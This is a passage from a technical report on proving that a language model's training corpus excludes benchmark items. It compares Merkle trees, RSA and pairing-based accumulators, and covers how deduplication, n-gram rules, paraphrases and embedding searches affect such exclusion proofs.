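The developer can avoid most of the wait by preparing. The chain of squares $g, g^2, g^4, \ldots$ depends only on $g$ and $N$, so anyone can compute it before the corpus exists and store 1,000 evenly spaced values. A thousand machines can then each handle one segment of $P$ in about an hour at Fabrot's speed, though the total work stays the same.

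Each absence proof needs another exponentiation of this size, because $b$ is about as long as $P$. A developer who computed 1,000 separate proofs would need more than a century of processor time at Fabrot's speed. With batching, one such exponentiation covers the whole benchmark, so batching matters even more to the developer than to the auditor.

### Who generates the modulus

Everything so far depends on the developer not knowing the factors of $N$. To see why, take the tiny modulus $N = 253 = 11 \times 23$ with $g = 4$. Anyone who knows the factors can work out that the powers of 4 repeat every 55 steps, so that $4^{55} = 1$. The exponents in the auditor's check then need to add up to 1 only after dropping multiples of 55. For the document with the prime 7, which is in the corpus,

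$$1 \times 105 - 7 \times 7 = 56 = 55 + 1.$$

The forged proof is $a = 1$ and $B = 4^{-7} = 141$. The commitment is $A = 4^{105} = 232$, and $232 \times 141^7$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 253, so the auditor accepts. Knowing the factors also removes nearly all of the computation, because the exponents shrink to the length of $N$.

Li and colleagues had in mind lists kept by a trusted manager, such as an authority that revokes certificates, and they let the manager know the factors of the RSA modulus. Camacho, Hevia and colleagues (2012) objected to this reliance on trust in *Strong Accumulators from Collision-Resistant Hashing* and proposed a scheme based on hashing. A developer who knew the factors could produce any exclusion proof an audit required, including false ones.

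The simplest solution is for the auditor to generate $N$ and keep the factors secret from the developer. The auditor can then rely on the proof without trusting anyone else. Other readers have to trust that the auditor never shared the factors, which may be acceptable, since they already rely on the auditor for much else. Bünz also mentions using an existing modulus whose creator promised to discard the factors.

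The same equations also work in other groups whose size nobody knows, such as the class groups of imaginary quadratic number fields. Anyone can generate one of these groups from a public random string, so no secret is needed. Bünz says that their elements are slightly smaller than those of RSA at equal security, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider class groups too slow in practice.

### Pairing-based accumulators

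Pairing-based accumulators represent the corpus as a polynomial whose roots are the documents. They work with points on an elliptic curve, where computing $g^u$ from $u$ is easy but recovering $u$ from $g^u$ is infeasible. A pairing is a function $e$ with the property

$$e(g^u, g^v) = e(g, g)^{uv},$$

which allows the auditor to check a multiplication of two hidden numbers. (Practical schemes use two related groups of points, a detail that makes no difference to the argument.) To set up the system, someone picks a secret number $s$, publishes $g^s, g^{s^2}, g^{s^3}$ and so on, and destroys $s$.

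For the documents 3, 5 and 7, the polynomial is

$$f(z) = (z-3)(z-5)(z-7) = z^3 - 15z^2 + 71z - 105.$$

The developer publishes $A = g^{f(s)}$, which anyone can put together from the published powers without knowing $s$. To show that 11 is absent, the developer divides $f(z)$ by $z - 11$:

$$f(z) = (z - 11)(z^2 - 4z + 27) + 192.$$

The remainder is $f(11) = 8 \times 6 \times 4 = 192$. For 7, or any other document in the corpus, the remainder would be zero. The proof consists of the remainder and the value $W = g^{s^2 - 4s + 27}$. The auditor confirms that the remainder is not zero and that

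$$e(A, g) = e(W, g^{s - 11}) \cdot e(g, g)^{192}.$$

Damgård and Triandopoulos (2008) added absence proofs to an earlier accumulator by Nguyen that supported only inclusion proofs. Both schemes rely on the $q$-Strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which implies that nobody can choose a value $c$ and compute $g^{1/(s-c)}$ from the published powers. A false absence proof for 7 would yield $g^{1/(s-7)}$. As with RSA, anyone who knows the secret, here $s$, can forge proofs, so the developer must never learn it.

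Pairing-based accumulators are more compact than RSA accumulators. They also need no primes, because a document's hash can serve directly as a root. Srinivasan and colleagues' proof for one absent item is 80 bytes, compared with 288 for RSA. Proofs can be batched here too, using a polynomial whose roots are the benchmark items. Thakur's *Batching non-membership proofs with bilinear accumulators* (2019) gave constant-size proofs for any number of absent items, and Srinivasan and colleagues' version is 144 bytes. They proved their version sound even when a dishonest party chooses the commitment, though under a stronger assumption than Nguyen's.

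The main drawback is the size of the setup, which needs a published power of $s$ for every document. Srinivasan and colleagues report 18 MiB for 131,072 elements, so ten billion would need about 1.4 TB. Someone also has to generate these values without keeping $s$. Groups of volunteers have done this in public ceremonies, where $s$ stays secret as long as at least one participant destroys their share of it. The larger of the two ceremonies Srinivasan and colleagues mention, for the AZTEC protocol, covers $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) elements. A developer could reuse its output by splitting ten billion documents into 75 parts, each with its own commitment. With one batched proof per part, the proofs would total about 11 KB.

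The work of committing to the corpus is comparable to RSA's. On Srinivasan and colleagues' machine, committing to 131,072 items took 24 seconds, compared with 134 seconds for RSA, including hashing to primes. The time grows somewhat faster than the number of documents, so a rough extrapolation to ten billion documents gives 50 to 80 days on one core, depending on how the developer splits the corpus. This work can run on many machines at once without a precomputed chain of squares.

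### When the corpus changes

Adding a document to an RSA accumulator takes one short exponentiation. If the new document has the prime $y$, the commitment changes from $A$ to $A^y$, and the developer does not have to revisit the rest of the corpus. Removing a document is harder because it means taking a root. But as Bünz points out, the inclusion proof for a document is the commitment to all the other documents, so a developer who has that proof can publish it as the new commitment.

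Existing absence proofs can also carry over. Li and colleagues find integers $a'$ and $r$ with $a'y = a + rx$, and replace the proof $(a, B)$ with $(a', B \cdot A^{-r})$. Suppose that a document with the prime 13 joins the corpus of 3, 5 and 7. The old proof for 11 had $a = 2$ and $B = g^{-19}$. Since $1 \times 13 = 2 + 1 \times 11$, the new proof has $a' = 1$ and

$$B' = g^{-19} \cdot g^{-105} = g^{-124}.$$

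It passes, because the new product is 1,365 and $1{,}365 - 124 \times 11 = 1$. If the new document were the benchmark item itself, with $y = x = 11$, no suitable integers would exist and the update would fail.

The same step can handle a whole benchmark and many new documents at once by using the products of their primes. For a million new documents, it takes about 256 million squarings, or six minutes at Fabrot's speed.

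In a pairing-based accumulator, nobody can add a document using only the old commitment, because that would require knowing $s$. The developer, who has the whole corpus, can compute a new commitment from the published powers, but has to process every document again.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could factor $N$ with Shor's algorithm, and a version of the same algorithm would recover $s$ from $g^s$. Its owner could then forge absence proofs in either kind of accumulator. Switching to class groups would not help, because a quantum computer could also compute their size. Merkle trees are much safer against such attacks. Christ and colleagues list plausible security against quantum computers among the reasons engineers prefer hash-based commitments.

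An auditor who checks and dates a proof before such machines exist can continue to rely on it, but questions asked later are more difficult. If an evaluator in the 2030s asks whether a new benchmark took its questions from an old model's training corpus, the developer could still answer with a Merkle root. An RSA or pairing-based commitment might no longer be good enough, even though the developer computed it honestly at the time.

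### Choosing between the four structures

The figures below are for a corpus of ten billion documents.

| | Sorted tree | Sparse tree | RSA accumulator | Pairing-based accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence proof, one item | about 1.1 KB on average | about 1.1 KB | 288 bytes | 80 bytes |
| Absence proofs, 1,000 items | under 1 MB | under 1 MB | 1.3 KB | 144 bytes, if one setup covers the corpus |
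| Developer's work to commit | sorting and about 20 billion hashes | about 2.2 trillion hashes, far fewer in a trie | 74 core-days to find primes, then 2.56 trillion squarings | roughly 50 to 80 core-days |
| Setup | none, but someone must verify the order | none | modulus with factors unknown to the developer | destroyed secret and about 1.4 TB of public values, less if split |
| Batching | proofs share some hashes | proofs share some hashes | one proof for all items | one proof for all items |
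| Quantum resistance | plausible | plausible | none | none |

For a single audit of a large corpus, a sparse tree or a trie is usually the best choice. A megabyte of proofs is easy to send, and the developer and auditor don't have to agree on who holds a secret. Trees can also be faster to check, despite their longer proofs. Christ and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a Merkle proof for a list of 1,024 entries took 1/400 as long to check as a proof from a scheme whose checking time doesn't depend on the list's length. A sorted tree is better only if the auditor is allowed to see every leaf hash and rebuild the tree, because it then requires the least computation from the developer.

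An RSA accumulator suits a corpus that keeps growing, if the auditor can supply the modulus. Its absence proofs contain no hashes of other documents, unlike those of a sorted tree. Li and colleagues note that someone who guessed the entire set could confirm the guess by recomputing the accumulator value $A$, and that including one random prime in the product prevents this.

Pairing-based accumulators are most useful for corpora of up to about 134 million documents, which an existing trusted-setup ceremony can cover. A developer could print the 144-byte proof next to a benchmark score, and any reader with the test items could check it.

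## Choosing what to commit to when the corpus is cleaned, deduplicated and split

The value of an absence proof depends on what the tree's leaves contain. Between downloading a corpus and training on it, a developer extracts text from web pages, deletes most of it, merges near-identical copies and cuts the rest into sequences of fixed length. If the developer computes the root at the wrong stage, the tree can lack a question that the model was trained on several times.

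### From the crawl to the training batch

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for each step of cleaning and deduplication. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the text and filtered out spam, repetitive pages and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, merging near-copies left 9.8 billion, and cutting repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The developers then chose a mix of topics, discarded the weakest documents and repeated the best ones up to seven times. With scientific papers, code and other sources added, the final mix had 5.93 trillion tokens, which they fed to the model in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

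Developers remove benchmark overlaps at different points. *FLUX* (2026) removed them from the raw pool, before any other cleaning. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which translated an English corpus into many languages, searched for overlaps in the English originals because a text search can miss a translated question. Olmo 3's developers built a new removal step for midtraining, a shorter phase on higher-quality data after the main training phase.

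| Root computed over | What an absence proof shows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled HTML | very little | formatting tags can interrupt the text of a question |
| Extracted text | no extracted page equals the item | the developer cannot prove exclusion of an item that it found and removed later |
| Cleaned, deduplicated documents | no surviving document equals the item | near-copies and quotations pass |
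| Training sequences | nothing useful by itself, since no sequence equals an item | the auditor needs evidence that training used them |

A root over the extracted text is a safe choice only if every later step deletes whole documents, because then an item absent at that stage stays absent. Translation, rewriting and cutting a passage out of the middle of a page all create new text, which could contain the item.

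The root over the training sequences fixes what the model was trained on, including the order and repeats, if the record of those sequences is accurate. Keeping an accurate record takes planning, even in an open project. The data mixes published for Olmo 3 are reconstructions of what was sampled during training, and they list every document that contributed at least one token. A developer who wants to prove exclusion should hash each batch as the training program loads it.

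### How deduplication hides a question

Removing exact copies does no harm to an absence proof, because a sorted or sparse tree holds each distinct text only once anyway. Merging near-copies is much riskier. The usual method, MinHash, treats a document as a set of shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two such sets, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both:

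$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents. The developer instead applies many hash functions to each document's shingles and keeps only the smallest result from each function. For any one function, two documents have the same smallest result with probability $J$. The developer puts these values into $b$ groups of $r$ and flags a pair of documents if all the values in any one group agree, which happens with probability

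$$1 - (1 - J^r)^b.$$

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to select training data, used MinHash with 14 groups of nine hashes. These settings flag 99.9% of document pairs with a similarity of 0.9, 87% at 0.8 and 3% at 0.5.

Suppose that 1,000 web pages each consist of one benchmark item, a question and solution of 100 words. On 960 pages the text is identical to the original, and the other 40 each have a different one-character slip. A text of 100 words has 96 five-word shingles. A slip in the middle changes five of them, so an altered page shares 91 of 101 distinct shingles with the original, a similarity of 0.90. The filter in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) merges documents at a similarity of 0.8.

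Exact deduplication reduces the 960 identical pages to one, leaving 41 versions. MinHash deduplication then groups those into one cluster and keeps a single document, which for Olmo 3 was the most recently crawled. If crawl date is unrelated to wording, the original has a 1 in 41 (2.4%) chance of being kept. If it isn't kept, the remaining document differs from it by one character and has an unrelated hash. The developer can then give a valid proof that the benchmark item is absent, even though the model trained on the question and its solution, possibly seven times.

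Details unrelated to benchmarks can change this result. Olmo 3's developers ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the corpus. If the 41 versions were spread at random over 32 parts, the original would survive about 57% of the time, along with many of its near-copies. DataComp-LM's developers deduplicated their own corpus in 100 parts, and a single MinHash pass over the whole result would still have removed 85% of the documents as near-copies. The order of the steps matters too, because a developer who deletes exact benchmark matches *before* running MinHash removes the 960 identical pages but is certain to keep at least one altered copy.

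Substring deduplication removes repeated passages from inside documents. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the standard method, which joins all documents into one string and sorts every position in it by the text that follows. The sorted list, called a suffix array, puts repeated passages next to each other. RefinedWeb's developers removed every copy of a repeated passage, while Olmo 3's developers kept at least one copy of any repeated passage of 500 bytes or more.

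Removing repeated passages cuts text from the middle of many documents, so their hashes no longer match the pages they came from. It also joins the words on either side of each cut into sequences that appeared on no web page. The RefinedWeb paper also describes a variant that leaves the repeated passage in place and ignores the model's predictions for it during training. A commitment to the training sequences should therefore record which tokens counted as training targets.

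### Questions inside longer pages

A tree of documents also misses any question that appears within a longer page, because each leaf is a hash of the whole page. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an OpenBookQA question about a hawk's prey inside a research paper in the Pile, an open training corpus. They traced other leaks to online quizzes and to blog posts that quote benchmark items as examples.

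Infini-gram mini is a search engine for very large corpora. It uses an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes up 44% as much space as the text. The researchers indexed 45.6 TB of text and searched it for the questions or reading passages of 24 benchmarks. They took the 50-character substring starting at each word of a question or passage and measured what share of these substrings occurred anywhere in the corpus. They called an item dirty if at least 80% of its substrings occurred and clean if less than 20% did.

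Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public bulletin, extends the results to newer crawls. The table gives the percentage of dirty items. DCLM-baseline is DataComp-LM's corpus, and the last three columns are Common Crawl releases from 2025.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | 2025-18 | 2025-21 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
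| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For GSM8K, the rate jumped from 0.7% in one crawl to 74.2% in the next. A single page with a copy of the test set would be enough to cause this. Most matches are real leaks. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, and it found that 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, while 1% were false alarms. The search requires an exact match, including capitalization, so it probably misses some copies.

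### Making every n-gram a leaf

The developer can catch both near-copies and quotations by making every run of $n$ consecutive tokens a leaf. The evaluator splits each benchmark item the same way, and the developer proves that each piece is absent from the tree. With $n = 13$, an item of 200 tokens contains $200 - 13 + 1 = 188$ different 13-grams. If a web page quotes the item in full, all 188 are in the tree. If a copy has one changed token, at least 175 of them are.

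The storage and computing requirements are high. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the leaf hashes alone take up about 480 TB, or somewhat less because repeated n-grams share a leaf. A sorted tree of this size has a depth of 44, so the two full paths for one n-gram come to 2.8 KB, and the proof for the whole item is about 530 KB. A benchmark of 1,000 such items would need 530 MB, or roughly 160 MB if the developer sends each shared hash only once. An RSA accumulator would reduce the proof to 1.3 KB, but turning 15 trillion n-grams into primes would take about 300 core-years at the speed Srinivasan and colleagues measured.

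Committing to shorter n-grams makes the proofs smaller. If an 8-gram is absent from the corpus, so is every 13-gram that contains it, and up to six of a benchmark item's 13-grams can contain the same 8-gram. The developer can therefore rule out all 188 of the item's 13-grams by proving that 32 well-placed 8-grams are absent, which takes about 90 KB. This works only if all 32 are absent, and shorter phrases are more likely to appear in the corpus by chance.

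Authenticated substring search might avoid storing a hash for every position. In *Practical authenticated pattern matching with optimal proof size*, Papadopoulos, Papamanthou and colleagues combine an accumulator with a suffix tree so that a cloud server can prove its answer to any string search. The size of the proof doesn't depend on the length of the text. A suffix array for 15 trillion tokens would need about six bytes per position, or 90 TB. However, this kind of scheme protects the owner of a text from a dishonest server. The developer of a language model is both owner and server, and could leave a leaked passage out of the structure, so the auditor would still have to check that the structure is complete.

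An ordinary FM-index would be smaller still, at about 30 TB for 15 trillion tokens if they average about 4.5 bytes each, as in Olmo 3's web text. The developer could use it to find matches before committing, but it wouldn't provide proofs of the results. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof of whether a short string occurs in a long one. It uses the Rabin–Karp algorithm, which slides a window along the text and updates one hash at each step instead of computing it from scratch. The proof can keep the text private, but the developer's work grows with the length of the corpus.

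### Common phrases and overlap thresholds

The strictest matching rule counts an item as part of the corpus if even one of its n-grams is there. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, writes this rule as

$$\text{n-grams}(x) \cap \bigcup_i \text{n-grams}(x_i) \neq \varnothing,$$

where $x$ is the item and the $x_i$ are the training texts. Many clean items fail this test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a 13-gram audit of 12 benchmarks, in which the matches for BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU came from passages that resemble encyclopedic web pages, and did not give away answers.

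When a developer is only filtering data, such false alarms do little harm. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) deleted any document that shared a single 13-gram with a test item, and treated the resulting counts as upper bounds on real leakage. But in an exclusion proof, one common phrase makes an item fail, because the developer cannot prove that the phrase is absent.

One solution is to exempt common phrases. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ignores n-grams that appear more than 10,000 times in the corpus. This threshold leaves a wide margin, since the researchers observed that matches shift from benchmark text to common phrases at around 300 occurrences. In a proof, counting occurrences in the developer's own corpus is risky because a benchmark question copied by enough websites would be exempt. It would be safer to compile the list of exempt phrases from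 text older than the benchmark.

The parties could instead agree on a threshold, such as Infini-gram mini's 20%. An item with 188 n-grams could then have at most 37 of them in the corpus, so the developer has to prove that 151 are absent, which takes about 425 KB. The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the other 37, and if those are consecutive 13-grams, they cover 49 tokens, a quarter of the item, which could include the whole answer.

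### How developers define overlap

Definitions of overlap vary widely. According to Liu, for GPT-4 OpenAI looked for shared 50-character substrings, and for Llama 3 Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens. Three model reports from 2026 show more recent practice. *K2-Horizon* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* cover general-purpose models, and *MeditronFO* covers medical ones.

| Report | Text compared | Rule for removal |
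|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO* | 8-grams | a shared 8-gram makes a sample a candidate, and a token-by-token alignment then decides |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8-token n-grams of questions | a score of 0.85 or more, with rare n-grams counting more and a stricter standard for short items |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 8-grams and 13-grams of words, plus similarity of meaning | a language model judges the candidates and rates their severity |

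A tree of n-grams can support only rules that count n-grams, so it cannot show how Nemotron's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, would have classified a document.

These rules also compare one document with one item at a time, while a tree of n-grams pools the whole corpus. In the tree, 38 phrases from 38 unrelated pages count the same as 38 phrases from one page that quotes the question, so a developer who cleaned the corpus document by document could still fail a corpus-wide threshold.

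Whether a document is removed also depends on the denominator used to calculate overlap. *Infini-gram* (2024), the predecessor of Infini-gram mini, discarded a document if at least 80% of its own 13-grams were in the evaluation set. A 1,000-token page that quotes a 200-token question in full scores 19% and is kept. Nemotron's developers divided by the number of n-grams in the question, so the same page would score 100%.

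The share of documents removed is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark was in the corpus. K2-Horizon's developers found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any data source. FLUX's developers found only 243 contaminated documents among 62 million, but these overlapped with 517 benchmark items. K2-Horizon's developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they reported. To claim that the same corpus excludes the others, they would need to check those matches too.

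### Rules for the canonical form

The canonical form needs exact rules. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a report on an open corpus, gives a good starting point: normalise the Unicode characters, convert to lower case, split the text into words, drop very common words and then form 13-grams. For an exclusion proof, the parties have to settle several further points:

1. **Characters.** The Unicode standard NFKC replaces variants such as full-width digits with ordinary ones. It also turns x² into x2, which is acceptable as long as both sides do it.
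2. **Punctuation.** Replacing punctuation with spaces catches copies that differ only by a comma or hyphen. In code and formulas it would make 3 + 5 and 3 − 5 identical, so these need a separate rule.
3. **Words.** A model's own tokeniser is a poor choice, because it can split a word differently depending on its capital letters or the preceding space. The parties need a published rule that also covers languages without spaces. For *Beyond Rephrasing*, the developers counted each Chinese character as half a word.
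4. **Parts of the item.** In one MMLU leak that Xu and colleagues found, the benchmark numbered its options from 0, while the website used letters. Leaving out the labels avoids this problem.
5. **Short items.** The question "Where do you buy vegetables?" contains no 13-gram at all. Xu and colleagues found its exact words in an unrelated dialogue, so short items need their answer options or some other context as well.

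The developer should publish the program that computes the canonical form along with the root, before learning which items the evaluator will ask about. Otherwise the developer could pick rules that stop those items from matching text in the corpus. Even a good canonical form does not catch a reworded question, and a developer who knows the n-gram rule can edit text to evade it.

### Linking one root to the next

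The model trains on the original text, but the n-gram tree contains hashes of the canonical form, so the auditor needs to know that the hashed text came from the original. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) proposes a general method for connecting such steps. At each step, the developer checks the commitment to the previous output, runs the step, commits to the new output and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it did all this correctly. The auditor can then follow the chain of commitments from raw data to training data without seeing either.

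Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation of the full pipeline, and the first gap they identify is between raw data and training data. Researchers have built proofs for simple operations such as filtering and sorting tables, but they have given data preparation much less attention than running the finished model. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) counts two studies on verifying data and preprocessing and twelve on verifying a model's outputs.

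An exclusion claim needs only a small part of this chain. If the proof concerns the final training sequences, how or why earlier documents were removed doesn't matter, so the developer can skip the proofs for filters, MinHash and language-model judges, which would be among the hardest to produce. The developer must still show that every 13-gram in every training sequence, once in canonical form, is a leaf of the n-gram tree. This computation is simple, but a zero-knowledge proof of it would have to cover all 15 trillion tokens.

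Spot checks are a less demanding alternative. The auditor picks random positions in the committed sequences and asks the developer to prove that the 13-gram at each position is in the tree. Suppose the developer trained on one copy of the MATH test set, about 1.4 million tokens, and left its n-grams out of the tree. A million random checks would have about a 9% chance of exposing this, and 32 million checks would have a 95% chance. The inclusion proofs for 32 million checks would total about 45 GB. The auditor would also have to see the sequences containing those positions, which make up almost 2% of the corpus if each has 8,192 tokens.

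## Paraphrases, translations and near-copies

A hash-based absence proof misses reworded text because it depends on collision resistance. If a question and its paraphrase had the same hash, anyone could produce a collision by rewording a sentence. The proof therefore has to treat a paraphrase, or a copy with a one-character typo, as an unrelated text.

N-gram leaves catch small edits but not thorough rewording. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) rewords a GSM8K problem that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to begin "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", keeping all the numbers and the answer. The two versions share no run of more than four words, so even a tree of 5-grams built from the paraphrase would contain none of the original's 5-grams.

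### How much reworded questions raise scores

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the test questions of three benchmarks, then trained existing models on the reworded versions. Llama 2 13B rose from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K and from 54.8 to 89.9 on MMLU. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions instead raised the MMLU score to 93.7. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 81.1 after training on reworded Python solutions, but only to 48.2 with solutions translated into C. A search for shared 10-grams found none of the reworded MMLU or HumanEval items.

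These gains are close to a worst case, because the MMLU models were trained on the reworded test set 16 times. Schaeffer and colleagues contaminated much smaller models, which lost their advantage when the test was reworded, so the benefit from near-copies probably grows with model size.

Later experiments used translations and found smaller gains. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, added Arabic translations of MMLU test questions to the training data of four models, then tested the models in English. Mistral-7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama from 33.2% to 43.1%, and Qwen from 55.3% to 58.1%. Gemma rose from 22.0% to 28.4%, but guessing gives 25%. Two standard contamination tests that rely on the English text mostly failed to detect the translated questions. Results on XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, were mixed, perhaps because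 the test already gives the model the relevant passage.

Leaks also spread from English to other languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) cites evidence that models contaminated with the English version of a dataset score higher on its translations. In the same survey, 56% of dataset-language combinations relied on translated content. The owner of a translated benchmark should therefore request absence proofs for the original questions too.

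All these researchers planted the near-copies themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for near-copies that were already in Olmo 3's training data. They searched all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for *semantic duplicates*, texts that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in a different form. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks.

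They then ran the filters published for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 on these duplicates. The best, GPT-4's search for shared 50-character substrings, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. But exact matching did find verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of the post-training datasets. An ordinary absence proof would have failed for those items, which Olmo 3's developers have since removed.

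Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. To measure how duplication at that rate per question affects scores, they put 500 synthetic duplicates of 125 questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the set, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those questions than the same models trained on clean data. Because the researchers duplicated all 125 questions at once, duplicates made up 5% of the training set, a large share for a single benchmark.

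Near-copies can also include solution fragments and discussions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that these can still lead a model to the answer after the developer has deleted the original question.

### Retraining without the matching text

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested n-gram rules directly, by deleting every match and training again:

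1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of each document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 sequences.
3. They moved a 50-token window along the corpus and deleted its contents wherever they shared an n-gram with one of these sequences.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test.

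With $n = 50$, which deletes only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences, compared with about 1% with $n = 5$. These shares changed little between models of 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

The researchers searched the original corpus for a random selection of the sequences that the new models could still complete, and found near-copies of every one. Many came from web templates, such as a genealogy site's page about a surname, where only the name changes. The completions that remained under the 5-gram rule were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

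The 40% figure probably overstates the problem for benchmark questions. The researchers selected texts that a model had already memorised, which are more likely than most to exist in many versions. But the experiment suggests that no value of $n$ works well, because long n-grams miss near-copies and short ones match ordinary prose. The 5-gram rule deleted 31% of the corpus. A benchmark has far fewer 5-grams than 151,598 web texts, so filtering for it would delete less, but chance matches would still interfere with an exclusion proof.

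Liu and colleagues also tested deliberate evasion by building training sets that shared no n-gram with a chosen text. Models trained on these sets could reproduce the text word for word, and larger models generally succeeded more often. A dishonest developer could therefore train on a disguised benchmark, commit to every document truthfully, and still give a valid absence proof for every item.

### Proving that nothing similar is in the corpus

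To cover near-copies, the developer has to prove a stronger statement: no leaf lies within some distance $t$ of the benchmark item. For an item $x$ and leaves $d_1, \ldots, d_N$, this means

$$\delta(x, d_i) > t \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\delta$ is small for texts with similar content. The usual way to measure this is with embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

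A sorted tree cannot prove this statement. Vectors with hundreds of dimensions have no order that keeps all similar ones together, so a near-copy could be anywhere in the tree.

One way around this is to turn similarity back into exact matching, using a hash that similar texts are likely to share. MinHash does this for wording, but the two versions of the duck problem have no five-word shingle in common, so MinHash would treat them as unrelated. For embeddings, the developer can draw random planes through the origin and record one bit for each plane, depending on which side the vector falls. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ get the same bit with probability

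$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

The developer groups the bits, makes each group a leaf, and uses a batch of ordinary absence proofs to show that none of the item's groups is in the tree.

This is practical only for very close copies. Suppose the corpus has ten billion documents, and the parties want a 95% chance of catching a near-copy and at most a 5% chance of a false match. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the developer needs about 450 groups of 47 bits, and the proof is about 500 KB per item. At a similarity of 0.8, it needs about 2.2 million groups of 59 bits, and the proof is about 2.4 GB per item. These figures are optimistic because they assume that unrelated texts have a similarity of zero.

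### Comparing every leaf in zero knowledge

The developer could instead compare the item with every leaf and prove the result in zero knowledge. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) did this for a small image collection with ZKAudit, the system they present in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The developer first publishes commitments to its training data and model weights, and a proof that the weights came from training on that data. A copyright holder then chooses a function to run on the data. The developer runs it privately and publishes the result, with a proof that it ran the function correctly on the committed data.

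In the copyright audit, the function extracts features, similar to an embedding, from every training image and checks that they differ from those of the copyright holder's image. It checks every leaf, so no leaked image in the committed data is skipped. The audit of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At that rate, auditing ten billion documents would cost about $1 billion.

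That extrapolation is crude, because the price dates from 2024 and text may need a much larger network, such as the 8-billion-parameter embedding model that Spiesberger and colleagues used. Most of the billion dollars would pay for the proof rather than for computing the embeddings. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 GB of text in about two days on eight GPUs. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 11 GPU-years, or roughly $300,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

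### Searching a committed index

Newer systems avoid the full scan. Comparing a query with $N$ vectors of $D$ numbers each takes on the order of $N \times D$ operations, which is too many to prove for a large collection (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). In their system, *V3DB*, the developer groups the vectors into clusters in advance and proves that it searched the few clusters closest to the query. The search misses any closer vector in a cluster that was not searched.

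*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts at a fixed point and follows links towards the query, so it visits only a tiny part of the collection. On a machine with 96 processor cores, proving a search took 0.8 seconds for a million vectors and 2.0 seconds for 100 million.

Ten billion documents would fill 100 graphs of the larger size, so proving the searches would take 200 seconds per benchmark item, or about 56 hours for 1,000 items. If the machine costs $10 an hour, the total would be under $600. Text embeddings usually have more numbers per vector than the 128 in this test, which would raise the cost, but it would still be tiny compared with $1 billion.

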